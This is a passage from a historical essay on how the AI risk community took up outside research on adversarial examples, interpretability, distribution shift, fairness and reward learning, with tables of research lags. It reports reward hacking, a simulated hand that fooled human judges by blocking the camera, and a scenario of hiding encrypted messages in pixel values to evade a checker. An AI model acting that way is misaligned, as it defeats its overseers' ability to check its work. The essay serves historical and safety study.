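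Even the conflict between fairness criteria shrinks as predictions improve. With a predictive value of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, base rates of 50 and 30 per cent give false positive rates of 10 and 4 per cent, compared with 43 and 19 in the example above. Hardt and colleagues note that equalised odds gets easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate. Predictions of crime may never become that good, but the conflict does not seem to be a danger that grows with capability.

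The AI risk literature also focused mostly on a different difficulty, that designers would know roughly what they wanted but fail to write it down. In the COMPAS dispute, both objectives were written down precisely and both had defenders. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and better engineering could not have settled which error the courts should prefer. This difference only partly separates the two subjects, because whoever sets the goals of a very powerful system will also have to choose between the demands of people who disagree.

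Fairness researchers usually described their work in terms other than safety. Hardt and colleagues placed theirs in the context of anti-discrimination law, and Buolamwini and Gebru, who presented their audit at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, wanted companies to build "genuinely fair, transparent and accountable" products. In 2023 Gebru and three co-authors criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, arguing that it focused on hypothetical risks and neglected harms that companies were already causing. Their objection was mainly to the letter's priorities, and it is little evidence of whether fairness researchers in 2016 considered their work safety research.

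If safety-relevant research is research on failures that matter more in more capable systems, the work on misleading targets and superficial corrections qualifies, and the case for the rest is weaker. The work also counts as coming from outside the AI risk community, because its subject was discrimination and its aim was to prevent it. But much of it studied models that were not deep, so it is better evidence that people outside that community studied flawed objectives early than that they studied them in deep networks.

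## What did the AI risk community know of this work, and when did it use it?

By the middle of 2016, researchers outside the AI risk community had published on adversarial examples, the internal workings of networks, unfamiliar inputs and fairness. The community's research plans from those years show which of this work their authors cited. A citation is weak evidence that a finding mattered to them, because authors often cite papers that had no effect on their plans. Using the finding in an argument is stronger evidence, and running their own experiments that built on it is stronger still.

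### Plans before 2016

MIRI noticed early that it is hard to see how deep networks work. Its blog post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* appeared on 25 August 2013, less than a year after AlexNet's win and about four months before Szegedy's team reported adversarial examples. The post starts from the view that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but that people who can also see how it works have more ways to check it. Logic-based systems do well by this standard because people write out the system's knowledge as explicit statements, but neural networks do badly because an engineer can learn very little from the weights about why a network gave a particular answer.

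The only comment on deep learning itself in MIRI's post was that it too "tends to be non-transparent". The post treats deep learning as a different technique from neural networks, although it is a way of training them, so its author may not have known the field well. But a footnote cites a 2011 text by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng on finding the input that most excites a given unit. Erhan's team had published this method in 2009, and MIRI knew of it before Simonyan's team applied it to an ImageNet network in December 2013.

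In a post, MIRI suggested investing disproportionately in AI methods that are already transparent and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. It was unsure how far its division of methods into transparent and opaque would hold. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to inspect than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but that advantage might disappear with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano gave feedback on the post, and three years later both co-wrote "Concrete Problems".

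Sixteen months after the post, Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), but did not follow up the suggestion. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014), the same month Goodfellow's team published the fast gradient sign method. Four of its six topics concern the design of an idealised agent, such as how it should reason about a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two are how to make an agent accept correction and how to teach it what people value. The agenda, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, came with six companion papers on these topics.

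Soares and Fallenstein cited no research from any of the four strands, but they knew that programs could learn to recognise pictures and used this as an analogy. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats, but a program can learn one from examples, and it might learn human values in the same way. In their example of how this could go wrong, the training data labels many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be to value human-shaped things that look happy, and a machine with that rule might build large numbers of smiling mechanical dolls. The learner therefore has to notice what its examples leave open and ask its operators about it, a problem they called ambiguity identification.

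Torralba and Efros had measured a mild version of this failure in 2011, when their car classifiers did much worse on photographs from other collections. Soares and Fallenstein mentioned neither that work nor adversarial examples, which had been public for a year. They said they had kept to subjects few others were studying, so a subject's absence from the agenda is only weak evidence that they had never heard of it. But their example of a subject left out for this reason was program verification, and they gave no sign of having considered the weaknesses of deep networks and set them aside.

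In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a paper on research priorities, along with an open letter that thousands of people signed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say that the Institute's paper discusses AI accidents more briefly than theirs does, as one topic among several. They credit two informal sources from 2015 with inspiring parts of their paper: an essay Steinhardt posted in June on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI safe, and Christiano's blog on controlling AI.

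Steinhardt also discussed security with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then investigating the risks from advanced AI. *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) contains Open Philanthropy's notes of the discussion, held on 19 August. The foundation wanted to know whether any security research was attracting little investment but might become important as AI improved, and might need decades of work. Steinhardt talked about formal verification, which can prove simple properties, such as that a number stays within a range, but cannot yet express complicated requirements about the real world. He also worried that talented people were choosing machine learning over security. He described how AI might help a small group of hackers control a fleet of self-driving cars, giving each car different instructions.

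The notes do not mention adversarial examples, which were relevant to the question. These were a security weakness of learning systems, known for 20 months by then, and likely to matter more as people came to rely on such systems. The notes cover only the main points of the conversation, so Steinhardt may still have raised the subject. The notes also list him as a science adviser to the foundation, so he was part of the AI risk community by August 2015, ten months before "Concrete Problems".

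### Adversarial examples as an argument about goals

In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues included adversarial examples in their case for worrying about AI. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

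A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could collect its reward by switching off its camera, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking. One way to prevent this is to reward the robot for something closer to what people want, such as a clean office, but "clean" is an abstract idea that the robot would probably need a neural network to judge. They cite the 2013 and 2014 papers on adversarial examples to argue that such a network can be wrong in ways an agent could exploit. If the network gives some strange situation a score that is far too high, the agent has a reason to bring that situation about.

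The reasoning is easier to follow beside the attacks on image classifiers. Let $\hat r(s)$ be the network's score for a situation $s$, and $R$ the set of situations that the agent can bring about. Apart from the cost of getting there, the agent is looking for

$$\max_{s \in R} \; \hat r(s)$$

An attacker who wants a photograph labelled "ostrich" solves much the same problem, with altered photographs in place of situations and the "ostrich" score in place of the reward. The robot's case needs no attacker, because the agent itself looks for the network's mistakes when they increase its reward, and it has no need to keep its changes small. A more capable agent would search better and could reach more situations, so the weakness would matter more as systems improved.

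In other ways the robot has a harder task than an attacker. It has to rearrange a real office and cannot set each pixel directly, and it would not normally have the gradient of its own reward network. No experiment in 2016 showed an agent finding an adversarial example this way, and Amodei and colleagues raised it as a possibility.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also borrowed some remedies from this research. It suggested adversarial training for the reward network, but warned that adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking. It also suggested turning the reward function into an agent that looks for situations the robot rates highly and a person would rate badly, and compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake data and another tries to detect it. Finally, it suggested that the domain-adversarial method, which engineers had developed to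 hide the source of a photograph from a network, might also hide from an agent how its reward is produced, which would make the reward harder to tamper with.

A month later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a second agenda for MIRI, this one about machine learning. It too used adversarial examples in an argument about goals. In its example, engineers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. If it makes whatever its classifier is most confident is a screwdriver, the result may be a bizarre edge case, such as an extremely tiny one. The non-screwdrivers used to train the classifier were ordinary objects, not the odd ones that a search for the highest score would find.

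Taylor and colleagues did not think adversarial training was enough, because it would require correct labels for many weird objects, and networks trained this way still had other adversarial examples. Their argument applies a result about small changes to images to the manufacture of physical objects, which is a large extrapolation. The fooling images that Nguyen's team published in 2014 are closer to the screwdriver case, since they came from a search for the images a classifier scored highest. Taylor and colleagues cited that work, but only as evidence that networks are overconfident.

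### Unfamiliar inputs

The community's 2016 plans devoted more space to unfamiliar inputs than to any other topic from the four strands. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often works on data unlike its training data and can detect when it is doing badly. Their evidence of overconfidence came partly from their own experience training speech recognisers, which often transcribed noisy recordings wrongly with high confidence. They did not use the fooling images here, although those were the best-known demonstration of the problem in deep networks.

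Most of the methods they reviewed came from statistics and economics. One is to give each training example a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_0(x)$ is how common the input $x$ is in the training data and $p^*(x)$ is how common it is in use. If night-time photographs make up 1 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the photographs in use, each one counts 50 times. The estimate then depends on very few examples and becomes unreliable. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Nobody can check this without labelled data from the new setting, so a system that relies on the assumption may fail without any warning.

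Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful about methods that assume less. Steinhardt and Percy Liang, for instance, were working on estimating a model's error rate on new data that has no labels. Such a method would only need to detect that the error rate on unfamiliar data was high, even if the model's answers there were wrong. The paper also proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and testing whether its confidence stayed accurate on noisy or accented speech. It suggested using Torralba and Efros's photograph collections for similar tests in computer vision.

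Taylor and colleagues treated the same problem under its 2014 name, ambiguity identification, this time connecting it to research on deep networks. They cited Goodfellow's and Nguyen's teams for the claim that networks are "notoriously overconfident", and Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout as progress. They also mentioned research on spam filters, where senders change their messages in response to the filter. But they explained the problem with an old parable about a network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. Ribeiro's team had documented the same mistake in its wolf classifier, but Taylor and colleagues cited that paper a few pages later, on a different subject.

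They were most interested in a method from 2008 called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis $h$ that still fits its experience in a set $H$, and answers only if they all agree:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if every } h \in H \text{ gives the same answer} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "I don't know", and the case then goes to a person. In the parable, a learner with one hypothesis about the type of tank and another about brightness would give $\bot$ for an American tank in sunshine. The person's answer would then rule out the brightness hypothesis. The ensembles that the DeepMind team proposed later that year also use disagreement, but they still give an answer, with a lower probability.

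KWIK suited MIRI because, under certain conditions, it makes no serious mistakes. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of that strength, and rejected another method because being right 95 per cent of the time was not enough when a single error could be disastrous. But KWIK's guarantee holds only if one of its hypotheses is correct, and efficient versions existed only for sets of hypotheses far simpler than a deep network. Taylor and colleagues wanted much stronger guarantees than outside researchers working on calibration and unfamiliar inputs were trying to provide, so the outside results were less useful for MIRI's agenda.

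Taylor also presented the problem to a general audience that year, in a talk at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. She listed ambiguous test examples and edge cases among six potential problems with highly capable systems.

### Transparency and fairness

Amodei and colleagues put transparency in a list of related subjects near the end of the paper, not among their five problems. They gave it one question and four references, two of them to work by Chris Olah, one of the paper's lead authors. Olah had helped make the DeepDream pictures a year earlier, so the short treatment cannot be due to ignorance.

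Taylor and colleagues wanted transparency so that a person could supervise a system whose bad behaviour is easy to carry out and hard to detect. For example, a program that writes novels might reword an existing book, and a reader might never notice. In their other example, one system draws pictures of cats and another checks them for hidden messages. The first system could encrypt a message so that only the recipient can read it, then hide it in the least significant digits of the pixel values. Those digits look random anyway, and so does the encrypted message, so the checker cannot find it, however intelligent it is.

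An overseer who could see the system's reasons would not have to judge it only by the pictures or novels it produced. Taylor and colleagues therefore reviewed ways of looking inside networks, including the work of Simonyan's team and of Zeiler and Fergus, which they called preliminary. They also covered LIME, but doubted that methods like it, which do not examine a model's internals, would work for highly capable systems. Their main objection was that none of this research dealt with a system that might mislead the people inspecting it. They were right, but researchers trying to repair AlexNet or explain a wolf classifier had no reason to study that problem.

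"Concrete Problems" lists fairness alongside transparency, privacy, security, abuse and policy. The entry on fairness is about making sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate, and it cites six papers, the oldest from 2008. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness but were discussing "another class of problem". They expected useful overlaps but did not explore any. Their definition of an accident includes harm from a wrongly specified objective, and a risk score has that fault if it predicts arrests when a court wants to know about crimes. The definition would therefore have covered some of the fairness work, and leaving it out was a choice about the paper's scope. Fairness was not one of the eight topics of MIRI's machine learning agenda either.

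"Concrete Problems" uses the papers by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's teams to support its argument about reward hacking, but it puts the fooling images and a paper by Papernot's team on attacking a network without access to it under security, in its list of related subjects. Amodei and colleagues seem to have separated them because they reserved "security" for harm by a malicious person, and no such person is involved when an agent exploits its own reward network.

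### Experiments and money

"Concrete Problems" proposed one or two experiments for each of its five problems but reported none. MIRI's machine learning agenda was also a list of research directions. OpenAI went further in a post of 24 February 2017, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, which describes adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. According to the post, people usually associate AI safety with the much harder question of how to control agents far more intelligent than humans.

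The post describes new experiments by researchers at Berkeley, OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University, and a similar study from the University of Nevada, Reno, all of which attacked agents trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games. The agents were trained with three widely used methods, and all three proved vulnerable. Changes to the screen too slight for a person to notice could make an agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have gone up, or stop it spotting enemies in another game. Most earlier attacks had been on classifiers, which only attach labels. These experiments showed the same weakness in programs that act, the type of system the AI risk community worried about most. They did not test the argument of "Concrete Problems", because an outsider altered what the agent saw and the agent was not exploiting an error in its own reward.

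OpenAI also explained why defences that hide the gradient fail, a year before Athalye's team showed this for defences accepted at ICLR. OpenAI concluded that adversarial training and defensive distillation hid gradients by accident, because adversarial examples made on another model often fooled the defended model when a direct attack failed.

The Future of Life Institute was giving grants for AI safety by 2015, and one of them supported Christiano while he worked on "Concrete Problems". Steinhardt told Open Philanthropy that other grant recipients might be interested in verifying complex systems. But neither Mądry's team nor Athalye's thanked a funder known for its concern about AI catastrophe. Robustness research was thriving with funding from other sources while the AI risk community was still writing its plans.

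### The record

In the table, "mention" means a citation that no argument relies on, and "argument" means a citation used to support a claim or proposal.

| Document | Adversarial examples | Looking inside networks | Unfamiliar inputs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, August 2013 | None (not yet reported in deep networks) | Mention | None | None |
| Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014 | None | None | None (problem described without the research) | None |
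| Open Philanthropy, August 2015 | None | None | None | None |
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Argument | Mention | Argument | Mention |
| Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | Argument | Argument | Argument | Not among its topics |
| OpenAI, February 2017 | New experiments | None | None | None |

Opacity is the only weakness that the AI risk community wrote about before most of the outside research on deep networks appeared, but the community gave it the least practical attention afterwards. MIRI recommended work on opacity in 2013, left it out of its agenda in 2014, and in 2016 cited other people's methods mainly to say that they fell short. Outsiders discovered adversarial examples, and the community took them up late but did more with them than with opacity.

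Personal contact may explain part of this. Amodei and colleagues thanked Ilya Sutskever for detailed feedback and Ian Goodfellow for helpful discussions, and both men had co-written the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The acknowledgements also include Jessica Taylor, who wrote with her co-authors at MIRI that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their topics. The findings could therefore have reached MIRI through a few acquaintances, without anyone there following the machine learning conferences, though the acknowledgements cannot show that they did.

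The earliest argument in the table that uses the outside results dates from June 2016, but the community may have used them earlier. Research plans usually record ideas that people have been discussing for some time, and "Concrete Problems" drew on informal writing from the year before. An earlier blog post or forum thread that used these results in an argument would move the date back, perhaps to 2015. It would not change what MIRI chose to put in its agenda at the end of 2014, a year after the first paper on adversarial examples.

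The 2017 experiments are the hardest entry to classify as outside or community work. The OpenAI post had six authors, including Goodfellow, whose time at OpenAI is a borderline case, and Nicolas Papernot. Both had been attacking and defending networks for years before the post. If the experiments count as outside work, the community's contribution up to February 2017 was the argument about rewards.

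## Does counting the outside work shorten the lag?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the AI risk community's first plan to base an argument on outside research about deep networks. It appeared in June 2016, 44 months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. Szegedy's team had reported adversarial examples in December 2013, 14 months after AlexNet. On this problem, counting outside work cuts the research lag from 44 months to 14, or by about two-thirds. It does not shorten the uptake lag, which is the other 30 months.

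### Lags by problem

The other kinds of outside work give very different figures:

| Problem | First outside result on deep networks | Research lag from AlexNet | First community argument using outside work | Uptake lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | 14 months | June 2016 | 30 months |
| Unfamiliar inputs | December 2014 (fooling images) | 26 months | June 2016 | 18 months |
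| Looking inside networks | June 2009 (activation maximisation) | 40 months before AlexNet | July 2016 | 85 months |
| Fairness | 2015 (hiding a protected attribute) | About 3 years | None by February 2017 | Not over by February 2017 |

The 85-month lag overstates how slow the community was. Erhan's team worked on networks with three hidden layers when few people relied on deep networks, and MIRI mentioned the method in August 2013. If the count starts with Simonyan's images from an ImageNet network in December 2013, the lag is 31 months, close to the figure for adversarial examples. The 18-month lag for unfamiliar inputs is probably an underestimate, because Torralba and Efros had measured the same problem in simpler classifiers in 2011.

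### Three counting rules and three clocks

Any single figure for the whole field's lag depends on which work counts and which milestone the lag is measured from. Besides AlexNet, two milestones are obvious candidates. In December 2013 DeepMind described a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. In January 2016 it described AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months later.

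| Work that counts | First example | After AlexNet (October 2012) | After Atari (December 2013) | After AlphaGo (January 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only work motivated by AI risk | "Concrete Problems", June 2016 | 44 months | 30 months | 5 months |
| Outside work on problems the risk community later took up | Adversarial examples, December 2013 | 14 months | 0 months | 25 months before |
| Any work on failures of learning systems | Spam filters, 2004 | 8 years before | 9 years before | 11 years before |

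The lag disappears if any work on failures counts, but a result about spam filters has little bearing on deep learning. Counting only the problems that the risk community later took up relies on hindsight and excludes any problem that outsiders studied and the community ignored, however serious it was. The 14-month figure also leaves out activation maximisation, which would move the start of outside work to 40 months before AlexNet.

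The two later milestones, the Atari and Go programs, fit the community's worries better than AlexNet does because they chose actions, while AlexNet only labelled photographs. Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made research on accidents more urgent: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy.

But if the lag is measured from a result about agents, it should end with research on agents. Adversarial changes to photographs are not evidence about a program that plays games, so the zero in the Atari column is only a coincidence of dates. OpenAI described attacks on game-playing agents in February 2017, 38 months after the Atari result and 13 months after AlphaGo. Measured this way, outside work on classifiers doesn't shorten the lag.

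The lag also depends on which event marks its end. MIRI remarked on the opacity of deep learning only 10 months after AlexNet, so the community was early if a remark is enough. The lag is 44 months if it ends with an argument that uses the research, and 52 months if it ends with an experiment. The 52-month figure counts the 2017 attacks on agents as the community's work. Classing them as outside work moves the end to the community's next experiment, in June 2017, and makes the lag 56 months.

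A remark is a poor endpoint for measuring the lag, because MIRI dropped the subject from its agenda the following year. Comparing 44 months with 14 also slightly understates the outsiders' lead, since it compares the community's research plan with the outsiders' experiment. The lag to an experiment was 14 months for outsiders and 52 to 56 for the community, so counting the outside work shortens the lag by more than three years.

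### What the outside work left out

The five problems in "Concrete Problems" were side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier research on each, which gives a rough idea of how much outsiders had covered. They found a sizeable literature on distribution shift and on safe exploration, which is about how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid disastrous trials. They found less on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that is impractical to check every time, and less still on reward hacking and side effects. Because they were proposing a research agenda, they had some incentive to call all five topics neglected, but they did not.

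*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review of the field, found that the technical and computational difficulties of reinforcement learning motivated most of the earlier research on safer agents. Explicit attempts to match an agent's rewards to human goals came later.

Outsiders had come across reward hacking many times, but in separate fields. Researchers using genetic algorithms, which improve designs by random variation and selection, had tried to evolve a circuit that kept time and got a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, whether or not anyone finds them useful. Economists had Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Few of these cases involved deep networks. Amodei and colleagues added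 the claim that the cases had common causes, which researchers could study together.

Research on side effects was scarcer because researchers met the problem only when their systems left environments where it could not occur. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that side effects were often impossible by definition in its own field, because an evolved robot could not damage itself or anything important around it. The paper sorted the field's difficulties under the headings of "Concrete Problems" three years after that list appeared, so ideas also spread slowly from the risk community to outsiders.

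The nearest outside tool for measuring side effects was empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's possible actions, $S'$ is the situation that results and $I$ is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways $p(a)$ of choosing actions. Researchers usually rewarded agents for having more empowerment, which led the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment instead, so that an agent would stay out of positions where it could do great harm. They found that empowerment is a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment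 even if its actions hardly matter.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that some of these problems had received little study because simple systems rarely show them. An agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. That is probably right, but the evolved radio shows that a very simple system could hack its reward harmlessly, so experiments on harmless cases could have started earlier.

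### Reward learning before 2018

Reward learning uses human behaviour, ratings or comparisons to infer what a system should aim for. It is the clearest case of outside work that started early, addressed one of the community's central problems and mostly didn't use deep networks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) groups the earlier methods by whether people give demonstrations, feedback on what the program does, or preferences between examples of its behaviour.

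Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the mathematics of learning from demonstrations in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. They started with the behaviour and asked which rewards would make it the best. Suppose there is a finite set of situations, and $R$ lists the reward in each. Let $P_*$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed behaviour, $P_a$ the same table for always taking action $a$, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

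$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1}R$ is the total future reward from each situation. The condition requires that no single departure from the observed behaviour leads to a higher total.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every behaviour is then equally good. So demonstrations alone can't settle what the demonstrator wants. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour is much better than the alternatives. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues instead assumed that people choose better courses of action more often but not always, which gives every possible reward a probability. Fourteen years after Ng and Russell, MIRI's agenda described a similar difficulty under the name ambiguity identification.

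Other researchers asked people for judgements instead of demonstrations. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced a system in which a person signals approval or disapproval as a program acts. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. People taught it to play Tetris this way. In 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues presented a program that infers the behaviour an expert has in mind from the expert's judgements of which of two short examples is better. They tested it with simulated experts.

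Deep networks arrived late in this research. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Oxford used one to represent the reward in inverse reinforcement learning in 2015, almost three years after AlexNet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach widely known, and it came from inside the risk community. The team worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had co-written "Concrete Problems" a year earlier.

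Their method trains a network $\hat r$ to score each moment of a short clip of behaviour. A person compares two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and the network's scores give a prediction of the answer:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^2_t)}}$$

If the scores in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 1, the network predicts an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the first. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's choices. The agent then learns to earn high scores through ordinary reinforcement learning, while people keep comparing new clips.

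Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People without special expertise gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of a person's time could teach a new behaviour. The researchers described the behaviours as considerably more complex than any previously learned from human feedback. "Concrete Problems" had suggested a similar test, in which an agent learns Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals.

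The lag for reward learning thus depends on what is counted. The idea is twelve years older than AlexNet, its first use with deep networks has a research lag of about 33 months, and the community's own experiment came 56 months after AlexNet. The boundary between outside and community work is also hard to draw because of Russell. He counts as outside in 2000, but by 2015 he had co-authored the Future of Life Institute's paper on research priorities, and in 2016 he helped to propose a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals. For this problem at least, the community took up some of the outside work because a researcher brought his own method with him.

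### Deception and systems stronger than their overseers

Before 2018 hardly anybody outside the risk community studied learning systems that might mislead the people checking them. Research on spam and adversarial examples was about people misleading programs. In generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014, one network misleads another to produce realistic images.

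The best early example came from the preference experiments. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object had instead learned to move between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people judging the clips as if it was grasping the object. Nothing suggests that the agent had any notion of the judges. It had learned to earn high scores from people who could see only one view, which is a mild form of the problem of supervising a system that finds tricks its supervisors miss.

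The community had thought about the problem but had run few experiments. Amodei and colleagues proposed trip wires, weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system so that they can detect and stop an agent that exploits one. They noted that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. They also suggested a second agent to look for errors in the reward, but it would have to be more powerful than the agent it was checking.

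Interest grew slowly even after 2017. In *AI safety*, a statistical study of publications from 1985 to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) reported that reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop a system safely) got less attention than other topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the research they reviewed into eight types of risk, and the least studied included agents that resist correction, rewrite themselves or tamper with their own rewards.

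Counting outside work does not shorten the lag on these problems, because there was almost none. It is harder to decide whether the gap was due to neglect. A classifier in 2013 had no overseer to mislead and no incentive to do so, so experiments on it would have taught little. But people were already judging a learning program in 2009 using Knox and Stone's method, and somebody could have asked then what happens when the person judging cannot see everything the program does.

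### How many papers?

The outside work grew quickly from a small start. Biggio and Roli noted at the end of 2017 that more than 150 papers on adversarial examples and defences had appeared as preprints in the previous two years, or about six a month. Carlini (2018) linked to a list of more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues counted over 3,000 in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) since their first survey, which covered research up to the start of 2018.

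These counts use different methods, but Biggio and Roli's 150 papers amount to about 1 per cent of the nearly 14,000 on Carlini's list when he stopped updating it. Most robustness research came after 2017, so anyone who judges how neglected the problem was in 2014 or 2015 by the field's present size will badly overestimate the effort at the time.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched 612,495 preprints from ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might concern defences. It notes that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The record of Mądry's method suggests that hundreds of papers can produce little progress on a problem.

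Some of the growth in safety research reflected the growth of AI research as a whole. Juric's study finds a sharp increase from 2015, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find one from 2016. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publication sped up after 2015 in all five of the subfields it examined. The number of safety papers could therefore have risen in those years while their share of all AI research stayed flat.

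Totals also depend heavily on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted by a group of conferences. It confirmed 34 as AI safety research in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Research on AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, with 318 papers in 2020. Counting ethics papers as safety research makes the 2020 total about ten times larger and reduces the rise in share from thirteenfold to roughly twofold.

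### Should the count be broad?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad count. They say that tying AI safety to the risk of extinction shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons. It may also mislead the public about the subject and put off people who doubt predictions of extinction. They see AI safety research as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, where people test systems, look for possible failures and try to prevent accidents.

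Their evidence comes from a search of two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, which returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. The representative works they list include domain-adversarial training, Hendrycks and Gimpel's method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the tests that exposed faulty saliency maps. None of this work depends on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, but all of it would help someone trying to make a more powerful system safe.

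Besides terms for AI, the search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is also a common word in statistics for methods that cope with outlying data, and the largest of the eight groups of papers concerned noise and outliers. One of the main clusters of terms covered older methods such as support vector machines and random forests. Juric's broader search included even more work on older methods. Among its papers' keywords, "deep learning" appeared 1,910 times, "decision trees" 1,017 times and "fuzzy systems", an older approach to reasoning with vague categories, 929 times. Much of the work in a broad count would have existed without AlexNet, so the count isn't evidence that researchers responded quickly to deep learning.

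Both studies also undercount the risk community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly excluded preprints and did not cover LessWrong, and they acknowledge that such forums are central to some groups working on safety. Juric and colleagues note that much interesting work appears only in preprints or blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. A comparison based on journals and conferences would therefore overstate outsiders' dominance.

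Even the broad review excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. Szegedy's team wanted to understand what networks learn, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted to make networks more accurate, so a strict reader applying this rule might exclude two of the most useful outside papers of 2013. A history of the outside work therefore needs to select papers by what they studied.

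Hendrycks and colleagues take a position between the two extremes. They define safety research as work that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but severe risks. They focus on problems that are expected to worsen as capabilities grow or to become harder for other reasons. If papers are judged by subject, this definition includes research on adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs but excludes most research on noisy data and fuzzy systems. The research lag on adversarial examples is still 14 months, and the gaps on side effects and deception remain.

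Whether to count the outside work depends on the question. It counts as evidence that the weaknesses of deep networks were studied after 2012, since Szegedy's experiments were just as informative without funding from the AI risk community. But it also strengthens the criticism that the risk community was slow to engage with deep learning, because research on adversarial examples was available to read before 2016.

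## Why was uptake slow?

Szegedy's paper was public from December 2013, but the AI risk community's research plans did not use it for two and a half years. Members and critics of the community have offered at least eight explanations. Each has to account for both MIRI's agenda of December 2014, which left out the research on deep networks, and two plans from the summer of 2016 that drew on it. Much of the testimony dates from 2022 to 2026 and comes from people arguing about how the community should change, so documents from the time deserve more weight.

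### Expecting another kind of AI

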